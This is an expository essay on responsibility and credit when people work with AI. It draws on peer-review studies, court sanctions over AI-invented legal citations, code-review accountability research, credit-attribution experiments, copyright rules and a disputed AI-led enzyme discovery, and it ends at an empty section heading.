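An editor who can't tell which reviewers used AI can't correct for any difference in how they score papers. Sharma, Joachims and Dean (2026) examined more than 125,000 pairs of papers and reviews from ICLR, NeurIPS and ICML in *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?*. They estimated the AI-written share of each text from its vocabulary and counted texts above 15 percent as AI-assisted. By this measure, 27 percent of the reviews at ICLR in 2025 were AI-assisted, but only 3 percent of the papers were.

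The average scores at ICLR in 2024 and 2025, on a scale from 1 to 10, at first suggested favouritism:

| | Other reviews | AI-assisted reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Other papers | 5.12 | 5.37 |
| AI-assisted papers | 4.15 | 4.78 |

AI-assisted reviewers scored AI-assisted papers 0.63 points higher than unassisted reviewers did, and other papers 0.25 points higher. But the two groups of reviewers were not necessarily scoring the same papers. When Sharma and colleagues looked only at papers that had received both kinds of review, the gap was 0.34 points for AI-assisted papers and 0.24 for other papers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

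They attribute this to AI-assisted reviewers being lenient towards weak papers in general. AI-assisted papers benefited more often because they were more likely to be weak. Some favouritism remains possible, because there were few AI-assisted papers at each level of quality and one analysis still found an effect among middling papers.

Sharma and colleagues also had GPT-4o, a 2024 model, review papers by itself. It gave almost every paper a 6 or 7, no matter how good or bad people had thought the paper was. Reviewers who used AI did distinguish good papers from bad ones, so they evidently didn't just copy such scores. King and Worthington's results suggest that newer AI reviews are much better, and the scoring problem may have shrunk too.

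This leniency is consistent with ICML's experiment. A quarter of a point on a ten-point scale is about 0.14 on ICML's six-point scale, and that experiment could not rule out an effect of this size on a single review. Such an effect on one of three reviewers could still matter for a borderline paper.

### Recording or labelling the AI's part

NeurIPS designed its 2026 experiment so that researchers would know what the AI had done. For each paper, volunteer reviewers were randomly assigned to work without AI, with an AI they could use freely, or with an AI and more structured guidance. The AI was built into the reviewing website, which logged all of the reviewers' requests and the AI's answers. Both the reviewers and the papers' authors had to consent.

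Area chairs assess the reviews without being told which group the reviewer was in, so their opinions of AI reviews can't bias their ratings unless they guess from the style. Researchers should also be able to use the logs to tell whether a criticism came from the AI or the reviewer raised it first, which they could not do with ICML's hidden phrases. But reviewers in the group without AI could open a chatbot in another window, and people who volunteer to have their conversations recorded may use AI more carefully than others. Reviewers wrote their reports between 29 May and 25 June 2026, and in September Kim and colleagues described the experiment as still under way.

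The AAAI conference on artificial intelligence took a simpler approach in 2026 by giving each of the 22,977 papers in full review one labelled AI review in addition to the human ones. Area chairs could tell that this review came from an AI, but the label did not show whether the other reviewers had also used AI. Those reviewers may have had less reason to submit a chatbot's review when the paper already had one. *AI-Assisted Peer Review at Scale* (Biswas et al., 2026) reports that the system behind the AI reviews was much better at finding scientific weaknesses than a model with a simple prompt. In the ICML survey, 54 percent of respondents wanted their conference to try something similar, and 30 percent were against it.

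## Who answers for a mistake that nobody can trace?

An organisation can hold someone responsible for an error without knowing whether a person or an AI made it. Courts already hold the lawyers who sign a legal brief responsible for its citations, whoever or whatever supplied them. This works well when the signers can check what they sign. It is less fair to people who had neither the time nor the authority to check, and a signature doesn't prove that anyone understood the work.

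### Causing, blame, explanation and repair

A person can be responsible for an error in the sense that they caused it, are to blame for it, have to explain it or have to repair it. One person is often, but not always, responsible in all four senses.

The developer caused the refund function's mistake with fixed-sum discount codes, because she wrote the two lines. How much she is to blame depends on what she could have known, so she would deserve less blame if nobody had told her that these codes existed. The colleague who approved the change didn't cause the mistake but may share the blame for missing it. If customers complain, the developer will have to explain what happened. If she has left the company by then, whoever maintains the refund function will have to repair it, even though that person did nothing wrong.

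People need to know how the work was made to find out who caused an error, and usually to decide who is to blame. But an organisation can decide in advance who must explain and repair errors, even when nobody can trace them. Suppose that after a year nobody remembers whether the developer or the assistant came up with the 90-day limit on refunds. The shop can still name someone who has to justify the limit to an angry customer or remove it, even if that person must admit that nobody knows where it came from.

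An AI can cause an error and, when asked, produce an explanation or a fix. But nobody can fine it or end its career, so a person or an organisation has to answer for what it does.

### Lacey v. State Farm

A dispute in a California federal court in 2025 shows how an error can pass through several people without any of them noticing. Jacquelyn Lacey was suing her insurer, State Farm, and wanted internal documents that the company said were legally confidential. The court had appointed Michael Wilner, a retired magistrate judge, as a special master to decide such matters on its behalf. Wilner asked both sides for an extra brief. Two law firms, Ellis George and K&L Gates, represented Lacey, and they produced theirs as follows:

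1. On 9 April, a senior partner at Ellis George, who was busy preparing for another trial, emailed an outline to K&L Gates. He had researched it with three AI tools. He didn't mention them or check the citations.
2. An associate at K&L Gates wrote the brief from the outline. He checked the cases he had found himself, but not the ones in the outline, because he believed that someone already had.
3. A K&L Gates partner made general comments on the draft and presumed that someone would check the citations before filing. Ellis George finalised the brief and filed it on 14 April. Its partner assumed that the people drafting the brief had done the checking.
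4. That afternoon, Wilner told the lawyers that he could not find two of the authorities as they had cited them. The Ellis George partner supplied replacements, and the associate checked those and told Wilner that the originals had been "inadvertently included". The firms filed a corrected brief about two hours after Wilner's message, with about half a dozen AI errors still in it.
5. The next day, Wilner ordered the lawyers to explain under oath what had happened and whether they had used AI. He also told them to have one of two senior lawyers personally check every citation.

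About nine of the 27 citations in the original ten-page brief were wrong in some way. At least two of the cases did not exist, and several quotations were invented. Even the partner who had used the AI tools declared that he didn't know whether a tool had given him false information or he had copied its results wrongly.

Wilner did not need to find out, because he concluded that the lawyers had collectively acted in a way "tantamount to bad faith". He threw out all versions of the brief and refused Lacey's request for the documents. He also ordered the two firms to pay $31,100, with about $26,100 for his own fees and $5,000 towards State Farm's legal costs. The firms were jointly liable, so State Farm could collect the whole sum from either one and nobody had to calculate each firm's share of the fault. Wilner called the affair "a collective debacle". He did not punish any individual lawyer,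 because he thought their admissions and apologies were sincere.

### What disclosure and checking would have prevented

The lawyers had several chances to stop the errors, either by disclosing the AI research or by checking the citations.

| Moment | What the lawyers knew | What disclosure could have done | What a citation check could have done |
|---|---|---|---|
| The outline goes to K&L Gates | Only the sender knew about the AI | Warned K&L Gates not to trust the citations | Removed the errors before anyone relied on them |
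| K&L Gates drafts the brief | The associate knew he had not checked the outline's citations | Given him a reason to check them | Caught the errors |
| Ellis George files the brief | Each firm assumed that someone else had checked | Warned Wilner to be sceptical | Kept the errors out of the brief |
| The firms file a correction | They all knew that two authorities were wrong, but only the Ellis George partner knew about the AI | Told Wilner that more might be wrong | Caught the remaining errors |

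Disclosing that AI was used for the outline would have worked only by changing what other people did next, because it would not have shown which citations were false. It probably would have helped the associate, who was careful with his own research but trusted a senior colleague with the rest.

A citation check would have found the errors even if nobody had known about the AI. When the lawyers finally checked the citations, the two partners each listed ten corrections, some of them only to page numbers. The Ellis George partner said he was listing errors whether or not AI had caused them.

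But after Wilner's message, the lawyers needed to be honest with him as well as check the brief. He had found the false authorities persuasive and had almost used them in an order, so he needed to know how much else in the brief to doubt. The associate's reply made the problem sound like a clerical error. Wilner thought filing the second defective brief without mentioning AI was perhaps the worst of the lawyers' failures.

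### Responsibility by signature

K&L Gates argued that it had not used AI, had not known that AI was used, and had neither signed nor filed the brief. Wilner held the firm liable anyway, because its lawyers had put unchecked research into the brief.

Courts can more often rely on a signature to decide who is responsible. Under Rule 11 of the federal court rules, a lawyer who signs a document certifies that its legal arguments have a proper basis, as far as the lawyer can tell after a reasonable inquiry. In *Lexos Media IP, LLC v. Overstock.com, Inc* (2026), the U.S. District Court for the District of Kansas applied this rule to five lawyers in a patent case. One had used ChatGPT to find supporting cases without checking the results or telling the other four. All five had signed two briefs containing invented quotations and a nonexistent case.

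The court found that all five had broken the rule, because a lawyer who signs cannot delegate the duty to check. It then based each penalty on what that person had done. The $1,000 in the table follows from the total fines reported in Merken's *Judge fines lawyers $12,000 over AI-generated submissions in patent case*.

| Lawyer | Part in the briefs | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Co-counsel | Used ChatGPT and did not check the results | $5,000 fine, removal from the case and an order to report himself to disciplinary authorities |
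| Lead lawyer | Did not read the briefs | $3,000 fine and an order to improve his firm's procedures |
| Senior colleague | Did not read the briefs and was abroad on holiday | $3,000 fine |
| Local lawyer | Read the briefs but did not check the citations | $1,000 fine |
| Junior associate | Drafted other sections and made small edits | None |

The strength of this rule is that nobody has to trace the error. The court would have reached the same finding against all five lawyers even if none of them had remembered who used ChatGPT. It needed to know how the error happened only to decide how severe each penalty should be.

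The rule also removes a reason for lawyers not to ask whether their colleagues used AI. If lawyers had to answer only for AI use they knew about, they would be safer not asking. K&L Gates never asked where the outline's citations came from.

The proportion of AI text doesn't matter under the rule either. The lawyer who used ChatGPT said that people had produced about 95 percent of his brief. The court doubted this and pointed out that ChatGPT had supplied all the citations except some generic ones, and that every citation it supplied was faulty.

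Banning AI is a poor substitute for checking. K&L Gates blocked its lawyers from using AI tools until they had special training, and the lead lawyer's firm in the Kansas case did not allow AI at all. Both times, the errors came from a lawyer at another firm. The Kansas court therefore ordered the lead lawyer to adopt procedures to make his firm's citations accurate, rather than just repeat the ban.

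Judges do not all agree on how much each signer must do. Daily Journal's *Another attorney sanctioned for failing to check AI-generated work* (2026) reports that a California appeals court requires lawyers to verify all their authorities personally and ordered one to pay $1,500 for a brief with invented quotations. The District of Columbia Court of Appeals considered a brief that listed three lawyers and cited four nonexistent cases. According to ComplexDiscovery's *D.C.’s highest court struck a brief over four fake citations*, the judges held in September 2026 that every lawyer at the firm who signed "bears some responsibility".

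One of those judges, Stephen Glickman, wrote separately that this should not mean everyone checks everything. Some government briefs list the trial prosecutors, their section chief and the chief federal prosecutor, who cannot realistically check every citation in every brief that carries their names. Glickman would have each junior lawyer check the section they drafted and hold supervisors accountable for neglecting training and oversight.

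Glickman's approach requires some tracing again, because a firm has to know which lawyer drafted which section. The firm doesn't have to know which sentences came from an AI, which is far harder to establish.

### When the person who signs has little control

The main objection to responsibility by signature is that the signer may have been unable to prevent the error. Madeleine Clare Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that collapses in a crash to protect the people inside. Responsibility may fall on the nearest human even if that person had little meaningful control, as *When No One Owns the Judgment* (Ye, 2026) summarises the idea.

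The junior associate in the Kansas case came close to this. His seniors had asked him only to make limited edits to the work of a lawyer with 30 years' experience, not to review its substance. The court said they had put him in an "untenable position". It still found that he had broken the rule, but did not punish him. The lead lawyer, by contrast, could have read the briefs or kept his name off them.

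Holding the signer responsible for citations is also comparatively fair because they are easy to check. Anyone with access to a legal database can look up 27 cases, and Wilner found the first two errors by trying to read the decisions. Computer code can be much harder to check. A reviewer may have half an hour to review a change that would take a day to understand, and her manager may expect her to approve it. Her approval is then weak evidence that the code is safe. If the company blames her for every error she misses, the people who set her workload and chose the coding tools escape blame, although they had more control over how many errors would get through.

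Signers should therefore have enough time to check and the authority to refuse, and a manager who denies them either should share the responsibility. The Kansas court quoted a version of this principle from American Bar Association guidance, which requires managing lawyers to set clear policies on AI and make sure the people they supervise have training.

Responsibility can also seem to fall on nobody when many people contribute to a system, because it may be hard to find one whose actions explain the harm. Philosophers call this the problem of many hands, and Helen Nissenbaum applied it to computer systems in *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996). In the Lacey case, three lawyers each had an understandable reason to think that checking the citations was someone else's job. The Ellis George partner had sent the outline and approved the draft but left the citations to the people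 who wrote it, the associate had trusted a respected colleague, and the K&L Gates partner had only made general comments.

A signature solves this by identifying in advance who must answer. Wilner's order solved it by making both firms liable together without dividing the fault. This gets the costs paid, but it doesn't identify who has to work differently next time. It can also hurt people outside the firms. Lacey did nothing wrong and didn't have to pay any of the $31,100, but she lost her chance to get the documents. Glickman similarly objects that striking briefs punishes an innocent client for the lawyers' offence.

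### Unowned judgments

Someone can sign work and be ready to accept the blame for its mistakes without understanding it. Ye argues that this is the central problem with work done partly by AI, and that institutions have focused too much on whether people used AI. Ye calls a judgment "unowned" if AI helped shape it and no person or institution is prepared to stand behind it. To own a judgment, a person must understand it, endorse it and accept responsibility for its consequences, but doesn't need to have come up with it.

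The judgments in a peer review are the reviewer's own if she had a chatbot polish an assessment she wrote, but not if she submitted a chatbot's objections without being able to assess them. As at ICML, evidence that she used AI doesn't show which she did.

Even a complete record of the conversation would show where a criticism came from but not whether the reviewer later checked it and agreed with it.

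Ye therefore proposes "judgment ownership checkpoints". An institution would choose the most important decisions in a piece of work, and a named person would have to be able to explain each one, endorse it, respond to challenges and correct it if necessary. In peer review, these might be the judgments about the paper's novelty and weaknesses, and the final recommendation. In journalism, they might include how a story frames the facts and whether publishing it is too risky. Nobody would have to save every prompt. For the refund function, the shop could have asked the developer to justify any rule that affects what customers are owed. She would then have either defended the 90-day limit or realized that she couldn't.

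Ye's short position paper argues from examples and doesn't test whether such checkpoints work. The Lacey case suggests that they would miss some serious errors. In their sworn statements, the partners said that several of the false citations supported correct statements of the law, which Wilner considered a weak defence. If they were right, the lawyers could have explained and defended the legal argument, and would have passed a checkpoint about it, even though the quotations supporting it were invented. Somebody therefore has to check the facts as well as take responsibility for the judgment.

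The case also shows that AI use can matter in itself. If the associate had known about it, he could have decided how far to trust the outline. Ye accepts that asking about AI may still be useful, but does not accept that the answer shows whether anyone takes responsibility for the result.

### Owning a judgment one could not have produced

People can often check an idea that they could not have found themselves, so a reviewer may be able to take responsibility for an AI's point even if they would never have thought of it.

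Suppose that a paper claims that n² + n + 41 is a prime number for every whole number n from 0 upwards. The claim is true for the first 40 values, so a reviewer who tries a few will find nothing wrong. A chatbot suggests trying n = 40. The reviewer calculates

40² + 40 + 41 = 1,681 = 41 × 41,

so the number is not prime and the claim is false. She might never have found this example, but she can now explain it to anyone and needn't trust the chatbot at all. She owns the objection as fully as if she had discovered it.

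Other judgments are harder to adopt. If a chatbot says that a paper's main idea is not new and names an earlier paper, the reviewer can read that paper and compare the two. If it says that the idea *is* new, she would need to know the field well or search it thoroughly to confirm this. And if it objects to a statistical method she doesn't understand, she may be able to repeat the objection but not defend it when the authors reply. She could still pass it on honestly by telling the editor that an AI raised it and that she couldn't assess it, so that the editor could ask someone with the right expertise.

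A reviewer can answer for a judgment she could not have made herself, as long as she can test it without relying on the AI's own assurance. She doesn't have to be as capable as the AI, but she must know enough to recognise a bad argument.

It is hard to tell whether someone meets this standard. Most of the ICML reviewers who admitted using AI said they stood behind every substantive claim in their reviews, and Spinellis argues that programmers overestimate how well they understand AI-written code. If a form included the question "Do you understand and endorse this?", many people who don't would probably answer "yes" sincerely. An editor would learn more by raising a new objection and asking the reviewer to respond, though a reviewer working from home could have the chatbot answer that too.

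Owning a judgment also doesn't make it correct. The developer understood her two lines in the refund function, endorsed them and would have defended them, but they were still wrong. The shop benefits from her ownership because she can explain what she was trying to do and repair the code quickly.

### Shared accountability in code review

People are careful partly because of rules about who must answer for an error, but they may also feel that they owe their colleagues good work. *Accountability in Code Review* (Alami, Jensen and Ernst, 2025) examines this feeling among software engineers and what happens to it when an AI reviews the code.

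The researchers first analysed interviews in which 16 engineers explained why they felt accountable for the quality of their code. The main reasons were their own standards, professional integrity, pride in good code and concern for their reputation. The researchers then held four online focus groups with 23 other engineers. In the first hour of each, participants reviewed code together in assigned roles, such as junior developer or team lead. In the second, they discussed ChatGPT's reviews of code that 18 of them had submitted from their own work.

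Authors at first felt personally accountable for their code. When another person reviewed and approved it, that reviewer accepted part of the accountability. One participant said that after approving something, "I'm also on the line at that point, not just the author".

Participants felt that ChatGPT could not share the burden in this way. One said that if an AI reviewed her code, she would be the only person responsible for it. Another expected less accountability overall, because no one's pride or reputation was at stake. Being solely responsible might lead an author to check the code more carefully, but no longer worrying about a colleague's opinion might lead them to check it less. The study did not measure which happens.

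Several participants praised the AI's reviews, and one said that ChatGPT had raised security issues he might not have considered. But some said they would take its suggestions less seriously than a colleague's, partly because it did not know the rest of the program. One participant wanted to use it for a first check before asking colleagues to review the code.

The study is better evidence about how engineers think about accountability than about how they behave. The participants were freelancers in a simulated team, so they had little reputation to lose with one another. They always discussed human review first, which may have made the AI's lack of human qualities more obvious. The code also changed between the two halves, from short examples that a researcher had written to the participants' own work. The focus groups took place in February 2024, when ChatGPT had access only to the code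 the researchers gave it. A current tool that can read the whole program would remove one reason for distrust, but it still couldn't share the blame.

The engineers in Alami and colleagues' study discussed AI as a reviewer of code, not as its author. If an AI assistant writes the code and a person submits it, a human reviewer can still share responsibility with that person, provided they accept it. If an AI also reviews the code, only the person who submitted it can answer for it, and they may have read it only briefly.

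For *Quo Vadis, Code Review?*, Dorner, Bauer and colleagues (2025) asked 100 developers at five companies what they expected of code review over the next five years. Almost all expected AI to take an active part. They also expected to spend at least as much effort on reviewing as they do now. The researchers warn that people's understanding of the code and their sense of accountability for it could gradually weaken.

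## Who gets the credit for mixed work?

Credit depends on what a person contributed, so it is hard to assign when nobody knows which parts an AI produced. Responsibility is different, because a person can take it for work that someone else did, as a lawyer does by signing a colleague's brief. People tend to give an AI less credit than they would give a colleague for the same contribution. They also give a person less credit for a good result if AI helped, but they generally don't reduce the blame for a bad one.

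### Why credit differs from responsibility

The Association for Computing Machinery, a professional society that publishes computer science research, requires each author to "make substantial intellectual contributions to some components" of a work and to "take full responsibility for all content", as quoted in *Which Contributions Deserve Credit?* (He, Houde and Weisz, 2025). An author can therefore earn credit for one section and still be responsible for the rest.

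Several people can each be fully responsible for the same paper. If five authors accept that responsibility, a reader who finds an error can demand an explanation from any of them. But at most one of them could truthfully claim to have written the whole paper alone.

People also use credit to judge what someone can do. Suppose the online shop's manager is deciding whether the developer of the refund function could build a payment system. If the assistant wrote most of the function, the function's quality is weak evidence that the developer could write one unaided, but better evidence that she can direct an assistant and notice when its code doesn't account for discounts.

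*Explaining the Reputational Risks of AI-Mediated Communication* (2025) describes an experiment with messages of thanks and apology between friends who had planned a neighbourhood fair. When people were told that AI had helped write parts of a message, they thought the message revealed less about the sender's moral character.

Cao (2026) argues in *What Makes Creation Human?* that authorship depends on whether a person's own reasons shape the work as it develops, not on how many steps that person carries out. Counting contributions therefore doesn't settle who deserves the credit. Someone who sends a chatbot a hundred prompts and picks the best answer may only be choosing among options the chatbot produced.

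### How people split credit with an AI

He and colleagues surveyed 155 employees of a large technology company. Each imagined writing a document at work with a partner, an AI system for 77 of them and a human colleague for the other 78. The survey described 18 ways of dividing the work, which differed in the type of contribution, its amount, and whether the partner acted unasked. For each one, participants chose who should get authorship credit. The researchers converted the answers to a scale from −3 (the participant is the sole author) to +3 (the partner is the sole author), with zero meaning equal authorship.

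| What the partner does | Average score for an AI | Average score for a colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects spelling and grammar | −2.74 | −2.15 |
| Adjusts tone and style | −1.83 | −1.45 |
| Adds new ideas | −1.03 | −0.79 |
| Writes about half of the text | −0.67 | −0.16 |
| Turns the participant's notes into finished text | −0.04 | 0.17 |
| Writes the complete text when asked | 1.85 | 2.47 |
| Writes the complete text without being asked | 2.48 | 2.04 |

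Participants gave both human colleagues and AIs more credit for changing the content than for improving the form. They gave a colleague who wrote half of the text roughly equal authorship, but gave an AI that did the same only second place.

The AI scored lower than the colleague on 15 of 17 contributions, excluding an attention-check question. In the two exceptions, the partner acted without being asked, but neither difference between the AI and the colleague was statistically clear. Initiative mattered more clearly when participants judged the AI alone. They gave it significantly more credit for a complete text it wrote unasked than for one they had requested. Some explained that an AI needs a person to start the work, while others said that a person puts in effort or that readers can contact a human author.

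Small differences in the table mean little. The survey asked twice, in almost the same words, about a partner who writes the whole text on request, and the average scores differed by about 0.2 points. The gap between the scores for an AI that adds new ideas and a colleague who does the same is only slightly larger, and could be due to chance.

The participants all worked for one company, and nearly a third developed, designed or studied generative AI in their jobs. They also knew exactly what their imaginary partner had done, whereas real users have to remember it. People who write up a chatbot's idea often recall it as their own, so they may give an AI even less credit in practice than they think it deserves.

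### The AI ghostwriter effect

People can also withhold credit they know belongs elsewhere. In *The AI Ghostwriter Effect*, Draxler, Werner and colleagues (2023) asked 30 people to publish four postcards from an imaginary trip to New York. The participants wrote one postcard themselves. For the other three, they edited up to 30 words of an AI's draft, chose one of three AI texts, or accepted a single AI text unchanged. They then uploaded each postcard to a website and filled in a blank field for the author's name.

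Participants mostly said that the AI-written postcards should belong to the AI. Yet in each of the three AI conditions, only six or seven of the 30 named it as an author. The others usually gave their own names, even for a text they had not changed. Draxler and colleagues call this the AI ghostwriter effect. Forgetting can't explain it, because participants had only just received the texts.

The effect was much weaker in a follow-up experiment with 96 people. Participants received one text supposedly by an AI and another supposedly by a human ghostwriter called Sasha, although an AI had written both. This time they chose the author from a menu that included the AI, Sasha and themselves. Seventy-one people, or 74 percent, named the AI. Seeing the AI on the menu probably reminded them that they could name it, but the second experiment also differed in other ways, so the menu may not explain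 the whole increase.

In a study by Draxler and colleagues, 79 people credited the human ghostwriter and 71 credited the AI. The researchers report that this difference is highly significant, but their test result can't have come from these counts. They report a value of 31.92 from a test for paired answers, which can give at most 8 when the totals differ by eight people. The evidence that people credit a human ghostwriter more readily than an AI is therefore weaker than it appears.

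Signing a postcard is also different from claiming authorship of a scientific paper. People who sign greeting cards aren't claiming to have written the printed verses inside. Some participants may have used the author field to say who was sending the postcard. Others described the AI as a tool, like a word processor, that needed no credit.

The experiments took place in 2022 with GPT-3, before most people had used a chatbot. In a later survey by He and colleagues, participants on average thought AI deserved at least an acknowledgement for everything beyond spelling and grammar, which suggests that people do not object to crediting AI in principle. But the survey participants were judging what credit an AI should get, whereas the postcard writers had to put a name on a text. *Who Shaped What?* (2026), a study of image editing, also warns against using how active a person or an AI was as a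 direct measure of credit.

### Less credit for success, but no less blame

Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023) argued in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry* that using AI makes credit harder to earn without making blame easier to avoid. A person normally earns credit for a good text through skill or effort, and the AI may have supplied most of both. But carelessness is enough for a person to be blamed for a harmful text, and someone can be just as careless with an AI as without one.

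Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2024), in *Credit and blame for AI-generated content*, tested this with 1,802 people in the United States, Britain, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produced a blog post either by hand or with an AI, quickly skimmed it and published it. The post contained either useful information or harmful disinformation, and participants rated Robin's credit or blame from 0 to 100.

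The table shows how the average ratings changed when Robin used a standard chatbot instead of writing by hand. A programming error ruined this comparison in Singapore.

| Country | Credit for a useful post | Blame for a harmful post |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 24.7 points lower | 5.5 points higher, possibly by chance |
| Britain | 18.5 points lower | 11.4 points higher |
| China | 11.8 points lower | 3.1 points lower, possibly by chance |

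Robin lost credit in all three countries, and blame did not clearly fall in any of them. British participants blamed Robin more for using AI.

The loss of credit depended on the kind of AI. Participants who read that Robin had used a model trained on Robin's own earlier writing gave only 4 to 7 points less credit than for a handwritten post, a difference that could be due to chance. They apparently counted the effort behind the earlier writing. The experiment didn't test how much credit people would give someone who worked hard on an AI's draft, because Robin only skimmed the post in every version.

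An invented example shows what this asymmetry could cost a writer. Suppose that a good post earns her 75 points of credit, a bad one earns 75 points of blame, and 80 percent of her handwritten posts are good. Her average is

0.8 × 75 − 0.2 × 75 = 45 points per post.

If using AI reduces the credit for a good post to 50 points, roughly the American loss, and leaves the blame unchanged, the share of good posts *p* that she needs to break even is given by

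50*p* − 75(1 − *p*) = 45, so *p* = 0.96.

The AI would have to cut her failure rate from one post in five to one in 25 just to maintain her reputation, unless it also let her publish more.

Other studies found that AI offers its users little protection from blame. In *The Bot Made Me Do It*, 341 business students judged a colleague whose poor work affected their own, and they judged the colleague more harshly if AI was involved. In *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-human teams*, Nyilasy, Bastian and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 1,801 people about mistakes by a two-member lending team at a bank. The scenarios didn't show which member was at fault. Participants held a human member 7 to 14 points more responsible, out of 100, when the other member was an AI than when it was a person, even when they imagined being that human. The researchers attribute this to the belief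 that an AI has less freedom to choose what it does.

People sometimes blame the AI when they have that option. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reports that many mock jurors assigned fault to an AI system. When the researchers removed the AI from the parties jurors could blame, the blame often moved to its user or even to the victim. A user may therefore receive the full blame partly because the rules allow few others to be blamed.

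The AI may get some of the credit its user loses. Neuroscience News' *Who's to Blame?* describes a study in which people judged drivers who had consulted a navigation aid. Participants insisted that an AI assistant was just a tool, but still held it partly responsible for the outcome, more so when the outcome was good. They did not assign responsibility in this way to an aid without AI.

### What lost credit costs a worker

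Workers who get less credit can also be paid less. *The AI Penalty* (Kim, Schweitzer and colleagues, 2026) reports 13 studies, with 4,956 participants, in which people paid less to workers who had used AI. They did so whether the payments were hypothetical or real payments to gig workers, and regardless of what they thought of the quality of the work.

Paying workers less for using AI makes some sense if pay rewards effort and the AI saved them some, but less sense if the customer is paying for a result that is just as good. The penalty can even lead employers to prefer worse work. In *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), workers ranked profiles of other workers showing their accuracy and reliance on AI. Each percentage point of AI reliance counted against a person about 36 percent as much as a point of accuracy counted in their favour. Someone 10 points less accurate than another worker could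 therefore rank higher by relying on AI 30 points less (0.36 × 30 = 10.8).

A vague disclosure may make this worse. Christoph Riedl, a researcher on *The AI Penalty*, says in The Next Web's *Bosses want you to use AI. Then they credit the AI* that managers seem to assume the AI reduced the worker's role when they get no details. A worker who wrote a report and had an AI correct the grammar could lose credit for the whole report. Ye calls this ownership without credit, because the worker may understand and stand behind everything in the work. The risk of losing credit also gives people a reason to hide their use of AI.

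### Accusing authors of using AI

These penalties depend on what people believe, so they can also fall on someone who never used AI. In *Is This Book AI-Generated?*, Dibia (2026) examined how often readers voice the suspicion that AI wrote a book, using 863 one- to three-star reviews of 78 Amazon bestsellers. An AI model scored each review for how strongly the reviewer claimed that an AI had written the book, and a second model and a person checked samples.

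Thirty-eight reviews, or 4.4 percent, made the accusation. It was most common in critical reviews of books about generative AI, where it appeared in 13 of 37, or 35 percent. Gardening books came second with 5.7 percent. Dibia suggests that a book about AI makes readers think of AI, so they blame it when the writing disappoints them. Such books may also be more likely to contain AI text.

Some accusations of AI use came with good evidence, as when several reviewers of the same book independently complained of pasted chatbot answers or an author who did not seem to exist. Other reviewers used "AI-generated" as an insult for shallow or formulaic writing. Reviewers who suspected AI also complained more about shallow content and poor presentation than other critical reviewers did.

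Dibia did not establish who wrote the books, so the study can't show how many accusations were false. Some probably were, since most people are poor at recognising AI text and people wrote dull books long before chatbots existed. An author who wrote a dull book without AI deserves the complaint about dullness, but the accusation also takes away credit for writing it. If readers treated that author as the Americans in Earp and colleagues' experiment treated Robin, the false belief alone would reduce the author's credit by about 25 points out of 100.

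An author has few ways to answer an accusation of AI authorship, because a potential buyer can check a claim that a recipe fails or a fact is wrong but can't check how someone wrote a paragraph. Buyers may not see the problem in the book's average rating either. The most frequently accused book in the study had 4.1 stars, although half of its critical reviews mentioned AI authorship. The 4.4 percent is not the share of all readers who were suspicious, because Dibia deliberately collected harsh reviews and took those that Amazon's customers had voted most helpful.

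### Copyright in the human parts

US copyright law protects only the parts of a mixed work that a person created, and applicants must identify those parts themselves. The Copyright Office's registration guidance of March 2023 requires them to disclose any AI-generated material that is more than trivial, leave it out of their claim, and briefly explain what the human author contributed. An author who has a chatbot write two chapters of a novel can therefore register only the other chapters.

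The rule is easy to follow when the AI made a whole chapter or picture, but much harder when a person and an AI took turns sentence by sentence. Someone who misremembers which sentences were theirs can make an honest but wrong application.

Copyright also covers less than most people mean by credit, because it protects the way someone expresses an idea but not the idea. A student who wrote every word of an essay around a chatbot's thesis could claim the wording. A student who planned the whole essay but had a chatbot write it may deserve more credit for the thinking, yet might have little to claim, because the Copyright Office concluded in January 2025 that prompts alone do not generally give a user enough control over the result.

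Other countries divide the rights differently. Two Chinese court decisions had allowed copyright in AI-generated content if it was an original intellectual achievement, as He and colleagues noted in early 2025. British law gave the rights in computer-generated works to whoever made the necessary arrangements. A person could therefore own a text in Britain that nobody could own in the United States, even though their contribution was the same.

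### Hiring people for work that AI may have done

A university hiring a researcher cares more about what the candidate can do than about who owns a paper. A long list of publications used to be fairly good evidence of ability, but AI can now prove theorems and write papers. In *How Will We Judge?* (November 2026), the computer scientist Lance Fortnow discusses a proposal by a group of theoretical computer science faculty. They want hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onward, alongside any earlier ones, and to test how well the candidate understands them.

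The limit reduces the advantage of producing many papers with AI, and it gives a committee time to read the ones it considers. The committee can ask the candidate why a proof needs a certain assumption, or what would happen without it. A candidate who can't answer loses credit for the paper even if no AI was involved, so the committee doesn't have to find out which lines of the proof came from a model.

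But a candidate might learn to explain an AI's proof perfectly without being able to choose a good problem or invent a new method. Whether that matters depends on the job. A department that expects its researchers to work with AI may care most about judgment and understanding, while one that wants to know whose idea a theorem was would still need evidence of how the candidate found it. The limit could also favour established researchers, because it does not apply to work from before July 2026.

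### The disputed enzyme discovery

Unlike most of the people in these studies, who had a reason to play down the AI's part, a company that sells AI has a reason to emphasise it. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that about 950 Claude agents had searched DNA databases for 21 hours and found a new enzyme system. The system resembles CRISPR, a bacterial defence system that scientists use to edit genes. As of early October, nobody knew what it does.

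Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, disputed how new the discovery was. According to CNN's *Anthropic's 'Claude-led' CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy* (October 2026), he called it "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work that the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. He did not accuse Anthropic of deliberate copying, and thought it more likely that people had played a larger part in guiding the search than the company suggested.

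Anthropic denied that the Copenhagen team's conversations could have been the source. The company said that it did not train Claude on users' transcripts and that its biology team cannot access them, The New York Times reports in *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (September 2026).

That reply addresses the suspicion that the finding leaked, but not Mestre's suggestion about human guidance. Anthropic could be right about the transcripts even if its biologists told the agents where to look and which results to pursue. The biologists' instructions and the results they discarded would be better evidence of who deserves credit than the number of agents or how long the agents ran. In a study by He and colleagues, participants similarly gave an AI more credit for writing a text unasked than for writing one on request.

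If the Copenhagen team had already made the same finding, it deserves credit regardless of how much Claude did, even if Anthropic's search was independent. An outsider who sees only the announcement can't tell whether the search was independent.

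## Do people disclose their use of AI when asked?

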